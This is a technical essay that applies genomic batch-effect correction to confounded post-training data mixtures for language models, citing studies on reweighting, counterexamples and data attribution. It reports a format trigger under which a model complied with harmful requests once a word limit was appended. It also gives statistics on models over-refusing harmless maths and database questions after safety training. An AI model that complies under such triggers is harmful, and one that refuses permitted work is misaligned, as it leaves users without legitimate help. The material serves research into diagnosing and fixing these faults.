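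Correction software may return an answer even when the data can't support one. In the 2014 comparison of lean and obese men, the researchers ran ComBat on the confounded data. The number of differing sites rose from 25,650 to 94,191, according to Price and Robinson, although the balanced rerun found none. ComBat had probably removed differences between chips within each group but kept the difference between the groups, making it look more certain.

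Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects*, warn that batches typically differ much more than treatments do. Researchers who follow up only the largest differences in a confounded study will therefore tend to choose false ones.

### Partial confounding and two-step correction

Confounding is partial when the groups share some batches but in unequal proportions. Many researchers then subtract the estimated batch effects while preserving the group difference, and analyse the corrected table as if it came from a single batch. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that this can make results look more certain than they are.

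Estimated batch effects contain errors, and each error shifts every sample in its batch by the same amount. If one batch is mostly tumours and the other mostly healthy tissue, these shifts move the two groups relative to each other. An analysis that ignores batches doesn't account for this movement.

Suppose batch *i* contains *m*ᵢ tumours and *n*ᵢ healthy samples, with totals of *M* and *N*. The effective and nominal sample sizes for comparing the groups are

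*ν* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*n*ᵢ / (*m*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ)

*ν*₀ = *MN* / (*M* + *N*)

The estimated difference between the groups has variance *σ*²/*ν*, but the second step assumes *σ*²/*ν*₀. The two are equal only when every batch has the same proportion of tumours.

For example, if one batch has 1 tumour and 5 healthy samples and the other has the reverse, each batch contributes 5/6, so *ν* = 1.67. Ignoring batches, there are 6 samples of each kind, so *ν*₀ = 3. The second step therefore understates the variance by a factor of 1.8. With 100 times as many samples, *ν* and *ν*₀ would both be 100 times larger, so the factor would still be 1.8.

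In a large study with this layout, a test with a 5% threshold would give false positives about 14% of the time, nearly three times the intended rate. With a 0.1% threshold, it would give them about 1.4% of the time, or 14 times the intended rate. The relative error is therefore larger at the strict thresholds researchers use when testing thousands of genes.

Nygaard and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 20,000 genes with no group differences. They gave 10% of the genes a batch effect and used the same 1:5 and 5:1 layout with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. After ComBat, there were too many small p-values at all three sample sizes.

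Nygaard and colleagues also reanalysed a study comparing Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version. The study had 17 batches, several of which contained only one of the two drugs. The two-step method found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs. When they instead left the data uncorrected and included batch in the regression, they found 11.

In a more balanced experiment, the two methods found 1,003 and 377 genes. Its three batches had 6 treated and 2 control samples, 3 treated and 4 control, and 9 treated and 6 control, so *ν*₀ is only 6% larger than *ν*. Imbalance therefore probably explains only part of the difference in gene counts.

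Li, Zhang and colleagues, including ComBat co-creator Johnson, later proposed a remedy in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* (2021). Their method keeps both steps but calculates the correlations that the correction creates between samples and accounts for them in the second step. On the Copaxone data, the analysis found 1,928 differentially expressed genes with ComBat alone and none with the adjusted version. Other statistical models have found differences in these data, so the true number is uncertain.

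Li and colleagues also simulated data with the layout of a bladder cancer study, which had 57 samples in five batches. Three of the batches each contained only tumours or only healthy samples, so their 20 samples add nothing to *ν*. The formulas give a ratio of 1.9, which implies about 15.5% false positives at a 5% threshold. When the simulated batches differed only in their averages, ComBat produced false-positive rates of 14.6% and 15.5%. Including batch in the regression gave a rate of about 5%, which rose to about 8% when the batches also differed greatly in spread.

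Even random assignment can leave a small comparison unbalanced. Price and Robinson randomly distributed 30 placenta samples across their run of 84, so each chip held few samples from each of the three genetic groups. They found no differences between groups before applying ComBat, but two comparisons gave 9,612 and 19,214 differing sites afterwards. The false signal disappeared when they added 29 more placentas and estimated fewer batch effects. Similarly, a mixture can look balanced overall while the few hundred examples of one behaviour are badly unbalanced.

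A developer who tests for links between format and behaviour should therefore include the chunk in the regression instead of correcting the features first. The effective sample size also shows how little of a large mixture may be informative about a question. With the counts given earlier for LaTeX in Tülu 3's maths prompts, NuminaMath would supply about 98% of *ν*, although the other chunks hold four-fifths of the prompts.

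### Overlap between batches

*When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines a batch effect as a causal effect, the change in a sample's reading if the laboratory had measured it in another batch. Estimating this effect from ordinary data requires overlap, meaning that samples with any given combination of relevant properties could have ended up in any batch.

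Suppose one batch contains mostly young people and the other mostly old people. If the analyst includes age as a covariate, ComBat fits a straight line relating age to the reading and extends it to ages that a batch lacks. In simulations, this worked when the true relationship was linear, regardless of how much the batches' age ranges overlapped. When the relationship was curved, the correction was wrong unless the two ranges matched almost perfectly.

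Bridgeford and colleagues instead exclude people whose characteristics make them very unlikely to appear in one of the batches. They match the rest to similar people in a reference batch, run ComBat on the matched samples, and apply the resulting correction to other people only if they are similar enough.

The method is inconclusive if too few matches remain. Researchers tried it on 27 collections of brain scans, matching people by age, sex and continent. In 242 of the 351 pairs, fewer than 30 samples remained, so the researchers did not test for a batch effect. When overlap was low, a conventional test almost always found no difference, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that there was no batch effect.

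A developer could do the same with chunks by training a classifier to predict the chunk from content alone, then comparing only prompts that could have come from either chunk. Two maths chunks might have thousands of such prompts, while a maths chunk and a refusal chunk might have none. If there are none, the developer should report that they can't answer the question with this data.

Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Constructing a reference from the data afterwards still requires overlap between batches. In *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) build a "virtual" reference batch from pairs of similar samples in different batches, but acknowledge that weak overlap can make the matches unreliable.

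### Measuring the same sample in every batch

Researchers can create the overlap by including a reference sample, the same material measured in every batch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, as part of the Quartet Project. Laboratories measured RNA, proteins and metabolites (small molecules such as sugars) in cells grown from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. One twin's cells served as the reference, and the other three people's cells were the groups to compare.

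In the balanced design, each of 15 batches supplied one sample from each of the three people. In the confounded design, each person had five batches to themselves, with three samples in each. The researchers compared seven methods, including two versions of RUV:

| Method | Balanced | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Batch centring and ComBat | Worked | Failed |
| Harmony | Worked | Little or no benefit |
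| SVA and RUV | Worked | Often worked, but less reliably for metabolites |
| Ratio to the reference sample | Worked | Worked |

One test combined the three types of data and clustered the samples, and the clusters should have matched the three people. Centring and ComBat both scored 1, a perfect match, in the balanced design and about 0, the level expected by chance, in the confounded one.

The ratio method divides each reading by the reference sample's reading in the same batch. Suppose readings are twice the true concentration in one laboratory and three times the true concentration in another. A sample with a concentration of 10 reads 20 in the first laboratory, and a sample with a concentration of 15 reads 45 in the second. A reference sample with a concentration of 5 reads 10 in the first laboratory and 15 in the second. The ratios are then 2 and 3, which correctly show that the second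 sample has 1.5 times the concentration of the first.

SVA's success in the confounded design is consistent with the proof above. Each person had five batches, so SVA could estimate how batches varied within one person and remove similar variation between people. This assumes that batch effects follow the same patterns throughout. With only one batch per person, SVA would have had no within-person batch variation to estimate.

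Reference samples also have limits. The ratio is useless for a gene that is inactive in the reference, such as a male-specific gene when the reference is female. The reference must also stay the same over time, and nobody can add it to a finished study. The Quartet test was probably easy because the reference came from a close relative of the people under study. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation study in which the ratio method, like the others, got worse under strong confounding.

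The cost is low. Three reference samples in a batch of 96 add about 3.2% to the number of study samples.

Researchers can also remeasure some of the study samples. In the trial described in *Multi-omics Analysis of a Fecal Microbiota Transplantation Trial*, researchers measured 18 blood serum samples in both batches. For each sample, they divided the first reading by the second, then used the median ratio to adjust the second batch. *Batch effect correction with sample remeasurement in highly confounded case-control studies* (2023) provides a tool for planning such studies. The number of samples to remeasure depends strongly on how closely the readings in the two batches correlate.

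### Designs that allow correction

Batches don't all need to contain the same cell types. *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction* (Song, Chan and Wei, 2020) proved that several incomplete designs are enough for its statistical model of single-cell data, which has to infer each cell's type as well as the batch effects.

| Design | Requirement | Equivalent in a mixture |
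|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every batch contains every cell type | Every chunk contains every kind of request |
| Reference panel | One batch contains every type, and the others at least two | One general chunk contains every kind of request, and the others at least two |
| Chain | Each batch shares at least two types with the next | Maths shares two kinds of request with code, code shares two with science, and so on |

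All three are special cases of a connected design, in which any two batches are linked by a chain of batches, each sharing at least two cell types with the next. With a connected design, the model can separate batch from cell type. No method can separate them if there are two batches, one containing only cell types 1 and 2 and the other only types 3 and 4.

The model needs two shared types because it relies on the difference between them, which it assumes is the same in every batch. If the developer already knows what kind of request each prompt is, one kind that appears in both chunks is enough to link them, provided that the effects of chunk and content are additive.

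The conversations with real users in Tülu 3 might serve as a reference panel, because people ask chatbots about almost everything. A developer could compare the maths chunks with the maths questions in those conversations, and the refusal chunks with the dangerous requests.

However, the assumption that chunk and content effects are additive is doubtful for language models. Tülu 3's false denials occur on short questions about inventions, so the effect of the short-question format seems to depend heavily on the content. A chunk effect measured on one kind of request might not apply to another.

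### Bridging examples for a mixture

Developers could add bridging examples to link chunks, much as reference samples link batches in genomics. No published study appears to have tested this proposal on a post-training mixture.

One option is to write the same requests in every chunk's format and give each the response that its content calls for. A harmless request in the refusal chunk's template would get a helpful answer, and a dangerous request in plain prose would get a refusal. These examples supply the combinations missing from the first table. A model could predict refusals equally well from content or format without them, but once they are added, relying on format would give a higher loss than relying on content.

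A developer could keep some of these requests out of training and use them to test the finished model. If the model's refusal rate on the same requests changed with the template, the format would be the cause.

Another option is to write one set of prompts and have each chunk's original annotators or language model answer all of them under that chunk's guidelines. Because the prompts are identical, systematic differences between the answers must come from how each chunk's responses were made.

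Suppose 70% of the responses in chunk A contain code, compared with 10% in chunk B. On 200 shared prompts, chunk A's guidelines lead to code in 50% of answers and chunk B's in 20%. About 30 points of the 60-point gap come from the guidelines, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The rest comes from differences between the chunks' prompts, provided the shared prompts are typical of both chunks.

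These answers would be more useful for measurement than for training, since a model trained on all of them would learn to give conflicting responses to the same prompt. They also wouldn't show which guidelines are right, so if one chunk's guidelines call for a short answer and another's for a full explanation, the developer still has to choose between them.

Tülu 3 has 19 sources, so writing 500 requests in each source's format would take 9,500 prompts, about 1% of the fine-tuning mixture. At the Quartet rate of 3.2%, there would be about 30,000 prompts, or nearly 1,600 per chunk. Answering 200 shared prompts under each of 19 sets of guidelines would take 3,800 responses.

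A language model could write most of this cheaply, but people would need to check that each rewritten prompt still asked for the same thing. The guidelines for old public datasets may also be impossible to recreate, because the annotators have moved on or the language model used is no longer available.

Some combinations of format and content can't exist. For example, a question of the form "When did X invent Y?" can't be a request for a poem. The developer can leave these combinations out, because users can't write them either.

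A greater danger is that the bridging examples might become a recognisable chunk of their own. If one language model rewrote them all, they could share quirks of wording, and the trained model might learn to ignore format only when those quirks are present. Using several language models and some human writers would reduce this risk.

Nobody knows how many bridging examples a mixture would need. The closest evidence comes from Murray and colleagues' retraining experiments, in which adding correctly answered questions about real inventions made the model deny fewer true facts.

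## Correcting the mixture: reweighting, removing and rewriting examples

A developer can correct the training mixture itself in several ways:

| Change to the mixture | What the developer must know first | Wanted behaviour at risk | Closest step in genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give some examples more weight | The chunk and format of every example | Skills taught mainly by examples that lose weight | Spreading each group evenly over the batches |
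| Delete examples | Which examples cause the fault | Whatever else those examples teach | Discarding a bad batch |
| Add counterexamples | The trigger and the right response to it | The triggered behaviour, where a prompt does call for it | Running the missing combinations of group and batch |
| Replace a feature with random symbols | That the feature never matters to the answer | Answers that depend on the feature after all | Subtracting the batch effect |
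| Repeat examples in several formats | Which rewrites keep the meaning | Responses that should differ between formats | Measuring the same sample in every batch |

### Reweighting

In the earlier example of two chunks with 500 prompts each, LaTeX predicted code only because it predicted the chunk. Reweighting breaks the link between format and chunk by multiplying each example's training loss by

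weight = P(format) × P(chunk) / P(format, chunk)

The numerator is the share of the mixture that a combination of format and chunk would have if the two were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Plain prompts make up 55% of the mixture and chunk A makes up 50%, so plain prompts from chunk A would be 27.5% of the mixture if format and chunk were independent. They are actually 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.75.

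| | Prompts | Weight | Weighted prompts | Weighted answers with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A, LaTeX | 400 | 0.56 | 225 | 180 |
| Chunk A, plain | 100 | 2.75 | 275 | 220 |
| Chunk B, LaTeX | 50 | 4.5 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Chunk B, plain | 450 | 0.61 | 275 | 27.5 |

Code now follows 202.5 of 450 LaTeX prompts and 247.5 of 550 plain prompts, or 45% of each, so LaTeX no longer helps predict code. Each chunk keeps its total weight of 500, and the chunks' rates of code stay at 80% and 10%.

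Reweighting makes training noisier. The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which here is 1,000²/2,063, or about 485, so a weighted average over the 1,000 prompts is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 485.

If chunk A had no plain prompts, the formula would divide by zero. Reweighting can't correct complete confounding, because the missing combination has no examples to weight. Very rare combinations are nearly as bad. Only about 190 of the LaTeX prompts in Tülu 3's maths data come from outside NuminaMath. Each would get a weight of about 64, and together they would carry 81% of the weight of all the LaTeX prompts. The effective number of LaTeX prompts would fall from about 15,000 to 290, so the developer would do better to write more of these rare prompts.

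The developer should calculate the weights separately for each kind of request, because otherwise a few LaTeX prompts in a chunk of recipes would get huge weights.

These weights remove only the part of an association that comes from pooling. In the variant where 90% of chunk A's LaTeX prompts and 40% of its plain prompts had answers with code, the weighted rates would be 50% for LaTeX prompts and 25% for plain prompts. Weights that make format independent of behaviour would remove the remaining gap, but they would also remove legitimate links, such as answering in LaTeX when the user writes in LaTeX.

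Another option is to break the link between chunk and behaviour. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on text from several sources, such as clinical notes from two sites with different rates of drug abuse. A classifier can learn to predict drug abuse by recognising the site, which fails when the rates change. Their toolkit includes 19 training methods, and they found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. This makes sense when every source has the same task, but it would over-correct a post-training mixture, because a refusal chunk should contain more refusals than a maths chunk.

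### Does rebalancing work?

The best evidence that balance matters comes from classifiers. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples while holding the amount of data constant. At the same ratio, retraining only a classifier's last layer gave about the same accuracy on the worst-performing group as ordinary training. The paper concludes that getting the full benefit of retraining generally requires some form of group balancing.

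Results for language models are less consistent. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained 162 models on data with an artificial pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in some maths tests it barely changed or even rose. Reducing the share of spurious examples therefore often helps, but not always.

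Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights of groups of examples during training. A group could be one combination of chunk and format. After each step, the method multiplies the weight of group *g* by exp(*ηℓ*), where *ℓ* is the group's current loss and *η* controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It needs group labels but no target proportions, because it shifts weight towards groups with higher loss.

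However, a high loss doesn't always indicate a spurious correlation. A maths chunk could take most of the weight just because its problems are the hardest in the mixture. A large model can also lower its loss on a small group by memorising the examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the resulting model can be as biased on new data as one trained normally. The usual remedies are stopping training early and strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit individual examples.

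Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, tested group DRO on Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The task was to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians, and the groups were nine types of communication, such as shared decision-making. Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, by an average of 1.91 points on the main labels and 1.64 on the sub-labels. (The scores are F1, which combines missed and false labels on a scale of 0 to 100.)

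A gentler version helped at all four sizes, with an average gain of 1.08 points. It tracks each group's loss over time, adds a limited amount of weight to groups that stay difficult, and never reduces the weight of the others. But the groups were label categories, so the study doesn't test whether either version can break a link between format and behaviour.

### Removing examples and adding counterexamples

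Murray and colleagues tested whether changing the data would stop Tülu 3 from denying true facts about inventions. They trained models with different numbers of the roughly 250 examples that reject false claims, and with different numbers of new examples that accept true ones. Removing rejections and adding acceptances each reduced the false denials. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so they kept the behaviour that the rejection examples were meant to teach.

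The 250 examples belong to CoCoNot, the chunk that teaches the model to push back. In a second set of runs, the researchers varied the number of invention examples with and without the rest of the chunk. Removing the rest lowered how often models denied true facts overall, so other examples in CoCoNot had also contributed to the fault. A search for questions about inventions would have missed them.

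Deleting the whole chunk is riskier than deleting 250 examples because it could make a model more likely to accept other false premises or to flatter users. A test about inventions wouldn't detect either change. These experiments also didn't include the full reinforcement learning that follows in Tülu 3's training.

Removing examples can make a correlation less common in the mixture without making it less reliable. If a developer deleted half of Tülu 3's two-part maths problems at random, 93% of the rest would still end with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues varied how common and how reliable the correlation was separately, by training a grid of models that differed in the number of original problems and the number of similar problems with the phrase cut out.

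The models used the phrase less when the data contained fewer originals or more edited examples. Murray and colleagues concluded that Tülu 3 learns a probability of using the phrase. If a model trained on 30,000 examples with the phrase and 10,000 without it matched those proportions exactly, it would use the phrase 75% of the time. With the same 30,000 examples, lowering the rate to 5% would take 570,000 examples without the phrase, so cutting it from the originals takes much less work.

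Counterexamples are more efficient when the prompt indicates which response is right. If a prompt makes a claim about who invented something, a model trained on the relevant facts can learn to reject the claim only when it is false. A two-part maths problem doesn't indicate whether the answer should end by expressing a hope, so the model can only learn how often answers do.

The counterexamples also need to contain the trigger, because harmless data that lacks it can leave the trigger in place. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, compared matched and generic counterexamples. They trained "uncensored" models, which seldom refused anything, to refuse harmful requests. One version of the training data added about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The other added only 248 harmless prompts, which GPT-4o made by removing the harmful part of the harmful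 requests. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving them legally.

The table gives percentages for the Llama 3 model.

| Response | Before training | With 22,000 generic prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school maths problems | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refuses database questions | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
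| Complies with harmful requests | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched prompts did far better with about 1% as many examples, though the model became somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues' figures show that refusal rates on all five harmless test sets were still higher than before training, although their text says the method brought refusals below that level. They measured both refusals and compliance by searching for stock refusal phrases, which would miss a refusal in unusual words.

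### Filtering preference data

Deletion is harder when nobody knows which examples are responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a format trigger that appeared during the preference training of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction. For example, it refused every time when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

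The researchers looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before preference training and complied afterwards. For each, they fed both responses through the earlier model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from that on the harmful answer. The average of these differences is the probe.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activity on the rejected response from the activity on the chosen one.
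3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

They then changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
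| Remove pairs with responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote them | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs with the probe worked better than removing the same number with a language-model judge or a method based on training gradients. The probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient method. Both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest number of deletions.

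Filtering had no noticeable effect on maths or instruction following, while swapping slightly lowered maths scores. Both slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

The 84% is not directly comparable with the 63%. If the 20 models had written equal numbers of responses, removing four of them would delete about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the filter. The 84% is also the best result from several methods of selecting the four models, each of which produced a different set.

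In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request, so the filter worked largely by removing examples of the bad behaviour, whatever their format. This suits a behaviour that is never wanted, but it would be a poor way to correct rebuttals or code, because deleting every example would also remove the cases where they are appropriate.

### Rewriting examples

A developer can sometimes keep an example and remove only the part that causes trouble. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each response in a safety dataset into a refusal statement and an explanation of why the request is a problem. The researchers found that the refusal statement contributes significantly to false refusals. A developer could try training on the explanation alone, then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

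In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) used a language model to rewrite prompts for reasoning tasks, replacing the events in each problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", with randomly chosen capital letters. The letters couldn't predict the answer because they changed from problem to problem. Gui and Ji then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write out its reasoning and answer.

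The table shows the model's accuracy on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, first after training on the original text and then after training on letters.

| Test problems | 100 training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with common sense, as in training | 99.5 → 87.5 | 100 → 99.5 |
| Altered to contradict common sense | 70.8 → 82.5 | 74.0 → 93.0 |
| Made-up words | 79.0 → 81.0 | 83.8 → 96.8 |

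With the full training set, the model gained 13 to 19 points on the unfamiliar problems and lost almost nothing on the familiar ones. With 100 examples, it lost 12 points on familiar problems, although Gui and Ji say such losses stay within 3%. On a second benchmark, about cause and effect, rewriting raised accuracy by about 7 to 9 points with 100 examples but made little difference with the full set.

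The method has two drawbacks for a general assistant. Each user's prompt has to go through the same replacement before the model answers it. The names must also be irrelevant to the answer, which is true of a logic puzzle but not of most questions, since a model can't answer "When did *A* invent *B*?" without knowing what *A* and *B* stand for.

Repeating an example in several formats avoids both problems. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They kept a question only if at least three of four language models judged that it would still work in the new formats, which left 11,842 questions. The models also reviewed the rewrites. Human reviewers judged that 97.8% of the rewrites in a sample kept the meaning and 91.7% kept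 the answer, so even careful rewriting can add wrong answers to the data.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model, and measured how many test questions it could solve in all four formats.

| Training data | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only, same size as the 30% version | 12.1% |
| 10% of questions in all formats, the rest multiple choice | 16.2% |
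| 30% of questions in all formats, the rest multiple choice | 17.0% |
| Every question in all formats | 19.6% |

More multiple-choice training made no difference. Rewriting 10% of the questions gave over half the benefit of rewriting them all. Choosing the 30% on which the model had been least consistent raised the result to 17.8%, but selecting questions this way didn't reliably help a Llama model.

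This is encouraging for the proposal to write bridging examples, but the models were trained and tested on the same four formats. On an outside benchmark, full rewriting raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by about 1 point or less in each format. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a model trained on several formats will be unaffected by a format it hasn't seen.

A developer could also put every chunk into the same format, much as laboratories agree on a common protocol. Format then couldn't predict the chunk, but the model would get no practice with other formats. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested something similar on the single task of judging whether a passage answers a search query. Choi used the same instruction in every training example and measured how much performance varied across paraphrases of it.

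Fine-tuning reduced this variation by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, neither of the two main training instructions clearly changed it relative to the original model, but one left the model reliably more sensitive to wording than the other. Training on a single format can therefore make a model more robust to new wordings, at least on one narrow task, but the choice of format may matter.

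## Keeping the chunk label in training and averaging it out at use

A developer can also leave the mixture as it is and account for the chunks during training. Statisticians often do this with batches. They keep the original data and add the batch to the model as a covariate, a variable that the model takes into account alongside the one of interest. In the equation from the beginning,

*y* = *μ* + *βg* + *γb* + *ε*

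the regression estimates *γ* and *β* together, and nobody subtracts anything beforehand. The margin of error for *β* then includes the uncertainty about *γ*, which avoids the false certainty that comes from correcting first and analysing later.

Prediction is harder, because the regression needs a value of *b* for every new sample. A user's prompt doesn't come from any chunk, so a developer who trains with chunk labels has to decide what to do when the label is missing.

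### Averaging over the sources

One option is to work out the prediction for every possible source and average the results:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ*z* *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

Here *x* is the text, *y* is the label to predict, *z* is the source and *P*(*z*) is the source's share of the training data. The method, backdoor adjustment, comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Landeiro and Culotta adapted it to text classification in 2016. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), the task is to predict where Twitter users live, and the confounder is gender. If most of the training users from one city are women, a classifier can learn to associate that city with words that women use more often.

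In the earlier example with two chunks of 500 prompts, a model trained with chunk labels learns to answer with code 80% of the time for chunk A and 10% for chunk B, whatever the format. Averaging over the two labels gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45% for both formats, the same as reweighting.

A model trained without chunk labels differs from the adjusted model only in how it weights the chunks. It weights chunk A by the probability that the prompt came from it, which is 89% for a LaTeX prompt. The adjustment always gives chunk A a weight of 50%, so LaTeX can't affect the answer by making one chunk more likely.

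These weights would work poorly in a real post-training mixture, because chunks also differ in content. Tülu 3's safety chunks make up about 12% of its fine-tuning prompts. If the model refused everything under a safety label, averaging would make it refuse about 12% of geometry questions. A better weight would be the chunk's share of the prompts with similar content, *P*(*z* | content), which is close to zero for a safety chunk when the question is about geometry. The developer would then need a measure of content that doesn't also depend on format.

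### A test on clinical notes

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, by Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), tested the method on medical notes from two sources. "Confounding by provenance" is their term for the problem that Tan and colleagues studied, in which a classifier relies on recognising the site.

The task was to detect drug abuse in the social-history sections of 4,405 notes. Of these, 2,528 were about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW), and 1,877 were about intensive care patients in the MIMIC research database. The rate of drug abuse was 41.1% in the UW notes and 19.8% in the MIMIC notes, probably because the two sets were sampled differently.

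The researchers used logistic regression, which gives each text feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. They added the source as a feature and multiplied its value by 10. Regularisation discourages large weights, and a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The source feature could therefore account for more of the difference between the sites, and the words that reveal the source could account for less.

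Every training set had 2,000 notes, with drug abuse in 50% of the UW notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes, so *α*, the ratio of the MIMIC rate to the UW rate, was 0.4. The researchers drew test sets of 500 notes with values of *α* between 0 and 10, while keeping the overall rate of drug abuse the same as in training. For example, with equal numbers of notes from each source, swapping the two rates gives *α* = 2.5 and leaves the overall rate at 35%. They tried 1,287 combinations of *α* and the proportion of notes from each source, with five random draws for each combination.

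They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. When drug abuse became much more common in the MIMIC notes than it had been in training, the adjusted classifier scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary one with text embeddings, and 0.02 to 0.04 higher with features that record which words occur. When the shift went the other way and UW's rate became even higher relative to MIMIC's, the ordinary classifier scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher because its bias towards UW helped.

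*Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift* (Ding, 2024) repeated the comparison on three datasets. In each training set, one source's rate was five times the other's. The table shows average scores before and after adjustment.

| Text features | Ratio between sources reversed | Same ratio as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Which words occur | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.85 → 0.79 |

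The adjustment gains about as much in one column as it loses in the other. A developer who tested it only on held-out examples from the mixture would see just the loss. Real prompts probably fall between the two columns, so whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on how much they differ from the mixture.

Larger models may also benefit less. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023), from the same group, reports only a small improvement for embeddings from Llama 2. Before adjustment, these embeddings were already less sensitive to the shift than the smaller model's.

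### Single samples with no batch

Backdoor adjustment requires a list of sources. Frozen surrogate variable analysis (fSVA) instead estimates hidden factors for each new sample. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2013), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, designed it for clinics, where patients' samples arrive one at a time. Neither the batch nor the diagnosis is known, and one can't tell from a single sample how its batch differs from others. A user prompt also arrives alone, without a known chunk label or correct response.

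The method has five steps:

1. Run ordinary surrogate variable analysis on the training samples, whose diagnoses are known. This gives a weight for each gene, which is high if the gene probably responds to the hidden factors but not to the disease. It also gives coefficients for how strongly the hidden factors affect each gene.
2. Subtract the hidden factors from the training data and train a classifier on the result.
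3. When a new sample arrives, add it to the training table and decompose the table again with the same gene weights. This gives the new sample's score on each hidden factor.
4. Multiply these scores by the stored coefficients and subtract the result from the new sample.
5. Classify the corrected sample.

The weights and coefficients are "frozen" because the new sample doesn't change them. A faster version also stores the decomposition and calculates the new scores directly from it. With 100 training samples and 100 new ones, it took 1.3 seconds instead of 133.9 but lost some accuracy.

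In simulations, fSVA improved predictions when batch and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. With no correlation, the results were mixed, since batch had little effect on the predictions. The benefit shrank when the correlation exceeded about 0.85, because fSVA's first step could no longer separate batch from diagnosis. On nine real gene-expression studies, fSVA clearly improved accuracy in five. In one of the five, accuracy rose from 61% to 69%, and in the other four it rose by 1 to 3 percentage points.

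A developer could use fSVA for a classifier that works alongside a chat model, such as one that flags dangerous requests. If the classifier's dangerous training examples mostly came from one template, fSVA could estimate how much a new prompt resembles that template and subtract the resemblance from the prompt's embedding. But the chat model would still read the original prompt. The method also depends on new samples resembling the training samples, as Parker and colleagues note, so the estimate could be meaningless for a format that no chunk contains.

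### Source tags

The most direct way to give a language model the chunk label is to write it before the text. Researchers have tested such tags mainly in pre-training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document's site before its text, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model received the address as input but wasn't trained to predict it. For the last 10% of training, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

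A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A model trained with addresses throughout scored 50.3% when tested without them.

Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well as using the real address. The model therefore needed only a marker of which documents belonged together, which is what a batch covariate provides.

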